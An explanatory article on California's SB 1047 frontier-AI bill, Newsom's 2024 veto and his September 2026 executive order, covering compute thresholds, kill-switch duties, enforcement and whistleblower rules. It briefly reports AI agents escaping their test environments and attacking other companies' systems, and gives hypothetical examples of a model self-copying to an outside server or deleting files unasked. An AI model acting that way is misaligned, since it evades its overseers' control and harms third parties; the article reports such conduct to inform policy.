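# SB 1047, the California AI safety bill Newsom vetoed, and his September 2026 executive order

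## How the bill, the veto and the order are related

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on companies developing the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models, including being able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. On 18 September 2026, he issued an executive order asking state agencies for recommendations on AI safety. Jeanne Kuang (2026) of the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that some of the recommendations he requested had been part of SB 1047, and called this a "change of tune".

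The bill and the order overlap only partly. According to Kuang's summary, SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and to build a "kill switch", a means of shutting a model down in an emergency. It would also have exposed them to clearer legal liability if their technology caused harm. Executive Order N-9-26, which Newsom signed in 2026, does not list liability, but it addresses outside audits, the kill switch and the reporting of safety incidents, which the bill had also covered.

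Between the 2024 veto and the 2026 order, it was mainly the evidence that changed. In 2024 most of the harms that SB 1047 addressed were still hypothetical. Kuang traced the order to several incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) from the developers OpenAI and Anthropic left their testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies' systems. A researcher had also resigned from Anthropic that month with a warning that the technology could kill everyone, and several industry leaders had endorsed a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development down. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, describes lawmakers as facing an evidence dilemma, in which acting early may lock in rules that do not work and waiting may leave the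 public exposed to serious harm. Newsom's veto gave more weight to the first risk and his order to the second, though he also said in 2024 that the state could not wait for a catastrophe.

Three questions connect the two measures. What did SB 1047 require, why did Newsom reject it, and can the order take its place?

*Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) directed the Government Operations Agency (GovOps) to consult the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and send Newsom non-binding recommendations on possible "amendments to existing state laws". GovOps did so, and *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the resulting proposals on 18 November. They would still have to go through the Legislature. An editor's summary above Kuang's article overstated the agencies' task by describing it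 as developing safety "regulations", which are binding rules that an agency adopts under a power the Legislature has given it.

### Timeline

- 7 February 2024: State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduces SB 1047.
- 28 and 29 August 2024: the Assembly and then the Senate pass the final text.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes the bill.
- June 2025: a group of experts that Newsom convened in 2024 publishes its report on frontier AI.
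- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower law, also by Wiener, that requires developers to disclose how they manage risk.
- 9 September 2026: Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405, two laws on the outside bodies that check AI systems.
- 18 September 2026: Newsom signs Executive Order N-9-26.
- 18 November 2026: the state publishes the recommendations, under the title "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond".

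### Frontier models and training compute

All of these measures except the two laws on outside checkers mainly concern frontier models. A model is a program whose behavior comes from training rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. It contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a developer runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. A frontier model is among the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarize a contract and answer questions about chemistry, unlike a system built for one job, such as reading X-rays.

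A company has to know whether a rule applies to it, so "among the most capable" is too vague for a legal test. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute instead, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) set its threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros, and added a second condition, that the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had used the same compute threshold for a federal reporting rule, and Wiener said his bill drew heavily on that order.

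SB 1047 would also have placed duties on the operators of large computing clusters, defined as networked machines able in theory to perform at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at exactly that minimum, running at full speed, would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Real training takes longer because no cluster keeps up its theoretical maximum.

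One reason to count operations, even though the worry is about what a model can do, is that compute and capability have tended to rise together. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for an April hearing, opens by linking AI's recent advance to gains in processing power and the growth of large data sets. The relation between compute and capability is loose, but it is good enough to pick out the handful of models most likely to have new and dangerous abilities.

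Timing probably matters more. SB 1047 would have placed its first duties on a developer before training began, when there is no model to test but the developer knows roughly how much computing it will use. On the first day of training, a company could therefore determine whether it had to have a safety plan in place if the threshold was based on compute, but not if it was based on demonstrated abilities. Engineers can also calculate compute from the hardware and the running time, which leaves less room for argument than a word like "dangerous". Finally, a threshold set this high spares university laboratories and small companies, which was a selling point for the bill's supporters.

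A compute threshold is a weak test because it measures the effort of training a model rather than the danger the model poses. A smaller model trained on specialized data might be more hazardous in one field than a much larger general one, and as training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) called it "key to the debate" whether a rule should depend on a model's cost and the number of computations used to develop it, or on the system's actual risks. The bill partly addressed this problem by letting GovOps set a new compute figure by regulation, to apply from 2027. Despite his objection, Newsom later accepted a compute threshold in SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto and which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

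### Bills, vetoes and executive orders

SB 1047 and the 2026 order are different kinds of legal instrument, and much of the distance between them comes from that.

A California bill becomes a statute when the 40-member Senate and the 80-member Assembly pass the same text and the governor signs it or lets the deadline for a decision go by. The Senate first passed SB 1047 in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. Wiener amended it heavily in August after advice from the industry, and the Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16. Because the text had changed, the Senate had to vote again, and it passed the new version the next day by 30 to 9. If Newsom had signed the bill, it would have bound private companies directly, and the state's Attorney General could have sued a developer that broke it.

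A veto stops that process. The governor returns the bill unsigned, with his objections, to the house where it began, which is why Newsom addressed his message to the members of the Senate. A California governor can strike out individual spending items but must otherwise accept or reject a bill as a whole, so Newsom could not have kept the shutdown duty and dropped the compute threshold.

Under the state constitution, legislators can override a veto with the votes of two thirds of the members of each house, which means 27 senators and 54 members of the Assembly. SB 1047 had received enough votes in the Senate, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short. The Legislature had until 30 November 2024 to override the veto and did not do so. The last entry in the bill's history on the tracking site FastDemocracy, under *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*,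 is dated the day of the veto and shows the veto as awaiting consideration by the Senate.

An executive order needs no vote, but it reaches less far than a statute. California's Office of the Attorney General wrote in a 1980 opinion that the governor may issue directives "to subordinate executive officers concerning the enforcement of law", and that this authority comes from his position as holder of the state's supreme executive power. The California State Assembly likewise describes the governor as supervising the official conduct of all executive officers. In both descriptions, the governor's orders go to people who work for the state.

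The state constitution gives the power to make new law to the Legislature. *The Governor's Powers*, an article on SCOCAblog, a site that follows the California Supreme Court, states that executive officers cannot exercise legislative powers without some justification in the constitution. Imposing a new duty on private AI developers, with a penalty for ignoring it, would require legislative power. So Newsom can order GovOps to study a kill switch, but he cannot use the same order to make OpenAI build one.

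There is an exception for emergencies, and Newsom has relied on it before. The California Emergency Services Act gives the governor very broad powers during a declared emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, two members of the Assembly, James Gallagher and Kevin Kiley, sued over his emergency orders on election procedures, arguing that they conflicted with the Elections Code and that he was making law. A trial judge agreed and barred him from using the Act to change statutes. In 2021 the appeal court sided with Newsom on that point. It held that the Legislature could constitutionally delegate such broad emergency powers to him, as SCOCAblog's *Does California still have a meaningful separation of powers doctrine* explains. The exception does not cover the AI order, because Newsom declared no emergency in it. He cited only his general authority under the constitution and statutes of California,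 and he addressed every command to a state body.

An executive order can still affect private companies. A governor can tell agencies to carry out existing statutes sooner, which affects the companies those statutes cover. He can also set terms for what the state buys, as Newsom did in a March 2026 order on the civil rights and privacy protections that should govern the state's purchase and use of AI. Developers that want to sell to the state then have a reason to meet those terms, though they remain free to sell elsewhere. The September order uses only the first method, by setting deadlines for GovOps under the two auditing laws.

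The further executive order Newsom plans has the same limit. Kate Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, reports that he intends to issue it in the week of 7 December, so that agencies can start preparing for AI safety laws before the Legislature passes them. Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the November recommendations. He would like a special session, an extra sitting that a governor calls on a particular subject, so that the new laws could take effect sooner. But a new Legislature takes office on 7 December and Newsom's term is nearly over, so Wolffe thought the decision would more likely fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra. Becerra said in November that he intended to work with the Legislature to put "real shutdown authority into the law".

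## What SB 1047 required developers to do

SB 1047 would have imposed many duties in California law in 2024 on the companies that train the largest models, including a duty to be able to shut a model down. Some duties would have applied before training, some before the developer used or released the model, and the rest for as long as the model stayed in use. The definition of "covered model" determined which developers had to comply, and the definition of "critical harm" determined what they had to guard against. The enrolled text, the final version that both houses passed and sent to Newsom, differs on several points from the drafts that much of the public argument was about.

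### Which models the bill covered

Until the end of 2026, a newly trained model would have been a covered model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that much computing cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to calculate the cost from the average market price of cloud computing (computing power rented from someone else's data center) at the start of training, even if they owned their chips. From January 2026, the $100 million threshold would have risen each year with consumer prices in California.

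Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, incorrectly described the total of 10^26 operations as operations per second, a speed far beyond any existing computer.

Because of the $100 million cost condition, the price of computing could determine whether the bill covered a training run. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A run of slightly more than 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million and the model is covered, but at $1 it costs about $69 million and the model is not covered. The speed and both prices are illustrative. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the assumed speed, 16,000 chips would need about six months to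 perform 10^26 operations.

In this example, 10^26 operations cost $100 million at a price of about $1.44 per chip-hour. Above that price, the number of operations decides whether a model is covered, and below it the cost does. In *Guide to SB 1047*, a line-by-line commentary on the nearly final bill, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz was very confident that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by 2027, so that only the cost condition would matter. Market prices also vary by chip and rental term. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published *The Great GPU Shortage*, keeps separate price indices for most major AI chips and for rental terms of up to five years. The bill required only that the developer assess the cost "reasonably", which left a company near the $100 million threshold some room in choosing which average price to use.

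GovOps could change the operation counts but not the dollar amounts. It had to issue regulations by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, to update the counts as the technology changed. It had to consider federal thresholds, outside comments, and how much computing had gone into models that were reasonably likely to cause critical harm. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve each change. If GovOps adopted no regulation, the original counts stayed in force.

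Mowshowitz concluded that in practice GovOps could only loosen the test. If the computing for a model just over 10^26 operations already cost less than $100 million, lowering the operations threshold would cover no new models, while raising it far enough would exempt some expensive ones. That conclusion depends on prices falling as he expected. At $2 per chip-hour, as in the example above, $100 million buys only about 0.72 × 10^26 operations, so GovOps could have covered more models by lowering the threshold to that level.

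No publicly known model appears to have exceeded the compute threshold when Newsom vetoed the bill. The first to exceed it in the dataset behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train and that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25, roughly a fifth of the threshold. The bill targeted the next generation of systems, which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) described as "just beyond the horizon" of the flagship models of the day.

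The number of covered models would probably have grown quickly. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. The projection doesn't account for the bill's cost condition, which could have excluded some of them. For instance, Epoch's speculative estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26 operations. At the illustrative speed and $1 per chip-hour, that much computing costs about $104 million, just above the bill's $100 million threshold.

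The bill had a separate test for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data. A company that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model and took on a developer's duties for it. Starting in 2027, GovOps could also change this operation threshold, but not the $10 million threshold.

Smaller modifications produced what the bill called a "covered model derivative", a term that also included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. A developer's duties covered derivatives as well as the original model, so the company that trained a model had to consider what others might turn it into. Someone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no duties, according to an overview of the bill's last major amendments by Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund,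 which backed the bill (Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*). Mowshowitz took it that the original developer stayed responsible for these fine-tunes. That was probably the intention, but the definition was poorly drafted. It listed fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a literal reading excludes the cheapest ones.

### Critical harm

The bill was concerned with catastrophes and left ordinary harms to other laws. It recognized four kinds of critical harm, each of which a covered model or a derivative had to cause or "materially enable":

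- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attacks or gives precise instructions for them;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model acting with limited human oversight, where its conduct kills or badly injures someone or damages or takes property, and would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
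- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill set no minimum number of deaths or injuries for "mass casualties". It also set no dollar threshold for harm caused by weapons, so a weapons attack that caused enormous economic damage but few casualties could have qualified only under the category of other harms of comparable severity. Critical infrastructure meant assets, systems and networks whose loss would seriously weaken security, the economy, public health or safety in California.

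The definition of critical harm had three exclusions. One covered harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, such as bomb-making instructions that a model repeated from a public website. Calvin pointed out that this exclusion did not cover information that only a specialist could assemble, so a model that pieced together obscure virology papers into a method for making a weapon could still enable a critical harm.

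The bill also excluded harm from a model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to that software's ability to do damage. It also excluded harm that the developer had not caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing the model. In *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, supporters explained the last exclusion with the legal idea of a "but-for" cause, saying judges would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same harm without the developer's actions.

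In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to legislators before the final vote, a business coalition complained that the definition of critical harm was so broad that it included automated phishing campaigns, in which software sends fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. A phishing campaign would have counted only if it caused mass casualties, $500 million of damage, or something comparably severe, and also met the other conditions in the list.

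The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected instead to what the bill left out. In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill...*, an August 2024 article in *Fortune*, she pointed out that it did nothing about bias or deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). She was right about its scope. Its drafters had chosen to address rare, very large harms, so a company could have fully complied with SB 1047 while its model discriminated against job applicants.

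### Before training

Before training a covered model, a developer had to put three main protections in place: cybersecurity, the ability to carry out a full shutdown, and a written safety and security protocol.

Developers had to use cybersecurity measures to protect the model against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification. The protections had to be reasonable given the model's risks, including the risk from what the bill called "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled, well-funded attackers who can keep up an intrusion for a long time. Theft mattered especially because anyone who copies the file containing a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

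The bill's central requirement was a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out protections that, if they worked, would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care against producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to identify a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed such a risk. The procedure had to account for later changes to the model, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, and for the possibility that someone would use the model to build another model that was dangerous. The protocol also had to describe when the developer would carry out a full shutdown and how the protocol could be changed.

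Developers chose the contents of their safety protocols. The bill did not list tests that a model had to pass or specify an adequate level of security, but a developer had to state its protocol's requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether it had met them. A developer could have met this condition by promising to run a particular evaluation before each release and to hold the model back if the result crossed a stated line, but a promise to "take safety seriously" would not have been enough.

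The developer had to follow the protocol as written and put senior staff in charge of compliance. It also had to publish a copy and send one to the Attorney General. It could redact these copies only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and the Attorney General could ask for the full version. No state agency had to approve the protocol before training began.

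Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already voluntarily adopted policies that Anthropic (2024), in a letter to Newsom, compared to the protocols the bill required. But some developers had no such policy, others had been vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about what it did under its policy. Anthropic called the duty to adopt a protocol and be honest about it "a major improvement, with very little downside". That duty would have been less of a burden for Anthropic than for a competitor without such a policy, though the letter also criticized other parts of the bill that would have applied to Anthropic.

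### Full shutdown

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", a capability critics called a kill switch. This meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of all covered models and derivatives under the developer's control. Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, so a developer running a model on thousands of machines would have had to be able to stop it on all of them, along with any modified versions it was running.

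Before training began, the developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown "promptly". The bill did not define that word or prescribe a shutdown method. The supporters' summary listed full shutdown among the things developers could implement in their own way.

The developer, not the state, would have controlled the switch and decided when to use it. Unlike the 2026 proposal for state-ordered shutdowns, the bill did not authorize an agency to order a shutdown on its own authority. If the Attorney General sued, a court could have ordered a developer to stop an activity, but Calvin noted that the August amendments had removed full shutdown from the remedies named in the bill.

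The protocol somewhat limited the developer's freedom, because it had to describe in detail the conditions for a full shutdown and the developer had to follow it. If a company had promised to shut a model down if it copied itself to an outside server, the company would have violated the bill by leaving the model running after that happened. A company that wrote narrower conditions would have had more discretion, though a court could have counted a weak protocol against it.

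The bill required developers shutting down a model to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. If a hospital or an electricity company relied on the model, switching it off without warning could endanger people. The bill did not specify how to weigh that danger against the danger of leaving the model on, and it did not forbid disruptive shutdowns. Developers would have needed to know which important services depended on their models, and perhaps to plan for stopping some copies before others.

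The shutdown requirement was most fiercely disputed for open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the weights, so anyone can download a copy and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot shut it down. Li wrote in August 2024 that the kill switch would "devastate the open-source community", because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else might delete.

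The final text did not require a developer to stop copies outside its control. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, explains how the confusion arose. A June 2024 amendment limited the shutdown of derivatives, including unmodified copies, to those the developer controlled, but left the reference to "a covered model" without that limit. When Li wrote, a reader could therefore have thought the duty also applied to published models. The last amendments added "controlled by a developer" there too, which removed the basis for her objection.

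In Stanford Law School's interview *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, law professor Mark Lemley said that companies releasing open-source code cannot realistically track every change others make and ensure that an off switch still works. That is true, and it is the reason for the exemption, but it means the bill left a gap where a shutdown would be hardest. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, considered the gap dangerous because nobody could stop an open-weight model everywhere if that were ever necessary. The same gap existed for stolen models, because a thief's copy is also outside the developer's control.

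For an open-weight developer, the important decision therefore came before publication. The bill barred the release of any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the developer had to consider how others could modify the model afterwards. Brookings noted that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Because safeguards were so easy to remove, a jury might have found it careless to release a model with dangerous abilities. The bill could still have discouraged some open releases, though Brookings added that existing negligence law might already do the same.

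Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to check the identity of any customer using enough computing to train a covered model, and whether the customer intended to train one. They also had to be able to promptly shut down, themselves, any of their resources that the customer was using to train or run models. This could have stopped an open-weight model that a customer was running on a very large scale, but not copies on smaller or privately owned machines.

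### Before use or release

After training a model and before using or releasing it, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and record the tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The developer also had to take reasonable care to install appropriate safeguards.

The developer also had to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to the model. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) described this as tracing harms to the user, but the final text required tracing them to the model. After a cyberattack, for example, investigators would want to know which model had written or carried out the attack, even if they could not identify the person behind it.

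These duties applied to a company's own use of a model as well as to public release. The only exception was use exclusively for training, reasonable evaluation or compliance with the law. A developer could therefore test a model before completing the assessment, but could not have employees use it to write the company's software until the assessment was done. Covering internal use mattered because a powerful model can cause harm inside a company before any customer has access to it.

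The bill also prohibited a developer from releasing a model or derivative, or using it for anything outside the same exception, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This was not a licensing system, because the developer judged the risk itself and did not need the state's permission. The developer had up to 30 days after first using or releasing the model to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance.

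The bill did not automatically block the release of a model found to have dangerous abilities. The testing procedure could take safeguards into account, so a developer might have released a model that could provide detailed information about pathogens if it had good reason to think its safeguards would keep that information from would-be attackers. That argument would have been much harder to make for a model with open weights, because users can remove the safeguards.

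### Reasonable care and unreasonable risk

Most of these duties depended on what counted as "reasonable". Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence law, under which people who harm others through carelessness may have to pay for the damage. It means the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. A driver who speeds through a stop sign fails to meet this standard, but a driver who hits someone despite taking sensible precautions may not. The supporters' summary defined an unreasonable risk, almost circularly, as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. The bill did not set a probability above which a risk became unreasonable.

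The California Chamber of Commerce objected to this standard, asking in an alert whether a developer could ever reasonably go ahead with a model if it "cannot totally eliminate the possibility of a critical harm" by a third party in the future. Li similarly argued that developers cannot predict every use of their models. Both objections treated the standard as stricter than it was. Reasonable care does not require certainty, and the bill prohibited only unreasonable risks, which implies that some risk was acceptable. Brookings found that critics had overstated the strictness of even an earlier draft, which required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full certainty.

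The vagueness of "reasonable care" still made it hard for companies to plan. Courts usually define the term by looking at earlier cases and at what careful people in the same trade do. A doctor or a bridge engineer can consult a long record of both. Frontier developers had a much shorter record, and Anthropic's letter described the best practices in AI safety as "the subject of original scientific research". Two competent companies could have tested the same model and reached different conclusions about its danger, with no established rule to settle which was right.

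The bill listed factors that a court should consider, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of other developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. Comparing developers would have rewarded those that were more careful than their rivals. But it would also have tied the standard to the industry's habits, so a court might have been slow to condemn a weak protocol if everyone else's was equally weak.

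Mowshowitz defended the standard by comparing it with two alternatives. A checklist of required tests might soon have been out of date, and the other option was to make developers pay for any catastrophe, however careful they had been. A flexible standard lets the required precautions change as knowledge improves, and it takes into account both their cost and the danger. This is a good argument for using reasonable care to judge a company after an accident, but it is less reassuring for a company deciding whether to release a model, which has to guess what a judge or jury would later think. GovOps was to reduce the guesswork by publishing guidance by January 2027, which developers had to consider but did not have to follow.

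### After release

The bill required each developer to review its protocol and reassess its safeguards every year, because a model's risks can change after release even if its weights do not. For example, someone may find a way around its safeguards or connect it to new tools. A developer that materially changed its protocol would have had to publish the new version within 30 days.

SB 1047 also required each developer of a covered model to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2026. The auditor was to have access to unredacted documents and report in detail on the steps the developer had taken to comply, any failures, and whether the senior staff responsible for safety had real authority. The developer was then to publish a redacted version of the report and send it to the Attorney General. The requirement applied even to covered models that had shown no dangerous abilities,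 but the developer did not have to adopt the auditor's recommendations.

The bill gave GovOps until 1 January 2027 to issue binding rules for audits, a year after the audits were to begin. If GovOps had used all of that time, the first auditors would have had to rely mainly on "best practices", few of which existed. Anthropic also foresaw difficulty because auditors would have to check compliance with all of a developer's safety duties, including the duty to take reasonable care, which courts normally judge. Anthropic thought this could lead to clear standards if the state handled it well, but that otherwise audits might drift away from the most important safety questions.

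Developers had to submit the statement of compliance within 30 days of a model's first use or release and renew it every year while the model remained in use. The chief technology officer or a more senior executive had to sign it. The statement had to assess which critical harms the model might cause, describe how the signing officer had verified compliance, and assess the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent those harms even if the company followed it.

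Finally, a developer had to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had happened. An incident could take any of four forms:

- the model acting on its own in ways that no user had requested;
- the theft, escape, accidental release or malicious use of its weights, or unauthorized access to them;
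- the critical failure of a technical or administrative control;
- the unauthorized use of the model to cause or materially enable critical harm.

Developers would have had to report an event only if it also demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. A model that deleted a user's files without being asked would have acted autonomously, but its developer would not have had to report this unless it pointed to a much larger danger. Developers would have had to make that judgment within 72 hours, often while still working out what had happened. In its letter, Anthropic called the notice period too short. Mowshowitz replied to such complaints that 72 hours is a standard deadline for reporting cybersecurity incidents, and the bill did not require a finished investigation by then. The threshold was probably a harder problem than the deadline, because a company could have decided in good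 faith that an alarming event did not meet it, and the state might then never have learned of the event.

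## How SB 1047 would have been enforced, and what was cut before it passed

SB 1047 relied mainly on California's Attorney General, who could have sued companies in civil court for violations. Under the final text, the Attorney General could have obtained the largest fines only if a developer's violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat, but could have asked a judge at any time to order compliance. The July 2024 draft would have allowed fines without harm but required harm for the strongest court orders.

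### Fines and damages

The enrolled text tied the largest fines to the cost of the computing used to train the covered model, at average cloud prices at the time of training. The maximum was 10 percent of that cost for a first violation and 30 percent for any later one. The developer of the $139 million training run in the earlier example could therefore have been fined up to about $14 million for a first violation and about $42 million for a later one. For the cheapest covered models, which cost just over $100 million to train, the limits would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

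These sums were small compared with the harms the bill was meant to prevent. A $14 million fine is less than 3 percent of $500 million, the damage threshold in the definition of critical harm. The limits on fines were based only on what a developer spent on computing for a model, not on salaries, data or other costs. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a June hearing, described an earlier version in which the limits were percentages of the total cost of developing the model, excluding labor.

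These fines would have applied only to violations on or after 1 January 2026 that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that amounted to an imminent risk or threat to public safety. A single injury could have been enough, because the harm did not have to be a critical harm. Proving that the violation itself caused the harm would often have been harder. For example, if a developer failed to file its annual compliance statement and someone later used its model to cause a blackout, the Attorney General would have had to show that the missing statement led to the blackout. If a developer's treatment of a whistleblower broke the state's Labor Code, the Attorney General could also have sought a separate fine set by that code, without having to prove harm or an imminent threat.

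The bill set no limit on damages. The Attorney General could have sought legal fees, compensation for losses, and punitive damages, which California courts award for malice, fraud or oppression. After a catastrophe, the damages could have been many times larger than the fine. The final text did not specify whose losses the Attorney General could recover, though an earlier draft referred to people "aggrieved" by a violation.

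Victims could not have sued under the bill themselves. Two advocacy groups, Oakland Privacy and Q8 Empowering Change, asked for such a right during the Assembly hearings, but the Legislature did not add it. The Assembly Judiciary Committee thought existing law already let people sue a developer whose negligence injured them (its July analysis is collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047*, 2024). The bill would not have changed those rights, and plaintiffs could probably have used a developer's published protocol and audit report as evidence.

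Two further rules would have made it harder for developers to avoid paying. A developer could not have used a contract to shift its liability under the bill to its customers. A court could also have held each company in a related group liable for the full amount if the group had unreasonably structured itself to limit liability and that structure would have hindered recovery of the money.

### What the state could do before any harm

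The Attorney General could have sought an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, before any harm occurred. If a developer had started training a covered model without a safety and security protocol, the Attorney General could have asked a judge to order the company to adopt one, and perhaps to stop training until it had. The state could not have collected a fine for the missing protocol unless its absence was an imminent threat, but a company that disobeyed the judge would have risked punishment for contempt of court.

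The Attorney General could also have asked for declaratory relief, a ruling on what the law requires. This might have been useful because so many of the bill's duties depended on what was reasonable, and a judge could have settled a disputed point without waiting for someone to be hurt.

The Attorney General's office would have had to notice violations before it could use these powers. It would have received protocols, compliance statements, audit reports and incident reports, but the bill did not create a technical staff to read them. Legislative analysts estimated in August that enforcing the July draft might cost the state Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, from the high hundreds of thousands to the low millions of dollars a year. The state would also have competed for experts with companies that, according to the Department of Technology, often paid two or three times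 as much.

### The Board of Frontier Models

The Board of Frontier Models' only stated power was to approve or reject the regulations and guidance that GovOps wrote. It could not investigate a company, fine it or order a shutdown, though Newsom's veto message described it as a state entity that would oversee the development of large models.

That power still mattered because the regulations would have decided which models the bill covered from 2027 and how auditors had to work. The governor would have appointed five of the nine members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee would have chosen the last two members.

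The bill barred board members from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated. This would have made the industry seat hard to fill, because many people who knew how frontier models were built owned shares in the companies building them.

### Operators of computing clusters

The bill would have required cluster operators to check their customers, much as "know your customer" rules require banks to. The operator would have had to record the customer's identity, how the customer was paying, and what it wanted the computing for. If a customer repeatedly used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to check again each time.

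The bill also required operators to log the IP addresses customers used to access the cluster and the times of access. Operators would have had to keep records of their compliance for seven years and show them to the Attorney General on request. If a developer had secretly trained a large model on rented machines, the operator would have had a record of its access. But operators did not have to report suspicious customers, so the state would have needed to know which customer to ask about.

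When the bill was in the Assembly in July, it required an operator to be able to shut down resources that a customer was using to train a covered model. The final text extended this requirement to resources used to run models. Neither version stated when an operator had to use this ability.

Operators would have faced much lower fines than developers. The maximum was $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a total limit of $10 million for related violations. Operators could have been fined even if nobody was harmed.

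Auditors came under the same overall limit, but the drafting was careless. The bill singled out auditors who violated a paragraph that required developers to publish their audit reports, while the ban on lying in those reports was in the next paragraph. An auditor who lied would still have been liable under a separate clause covering intentional and reckless violations.

### Whistleblowers

California law already protected workers who reported illegal conduct to the government. In June 2024, current and former employees of frontier AI companies argued in an open letter that such protections were not enough, because many of the risks that worried them did not yet involve illegal conduct. They also wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking out.

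SB 1047 addressed both complaints. A developer could not stop an employee from giving information to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish the employee for doing so, if the employee had reasonable cause to believe the developer was violating its safety duties. The same protection applied if the employee reasonably believed an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if no one had broken a law and the model was too small to be a covered model. The Assembly Judiciary Committee and Wiener added this second ground in July, after the committee's staff cited the open letter.

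The whistleblower protection extended to contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. It did not cover leaks to journalists. Developers also had to set up an anonymous internal channel for complaints, send monthly updates to the person who complained, and share complaints every quarter with directors and officers not implicated in them. An employee who suffered retaliation could ask a court for a temporary order, so the whistleblower protection was the only part of the bill that a private person could enforce.

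These rules probably mattered more after the August amendments, because the state would have had no specialists of its own watching the companies. An employee might have been the only person able to tell the Attorney General that a company's compliance statement was wrong.

### CalCompute

CalCompute was to be a publicly owned cloud computing service for researchers and others who could not afford large-scale computing. It had supporters on both sides of the debate, including the startup accelerator Y Combinator, which opposed the bill, and the trade group Chamber of Progress.

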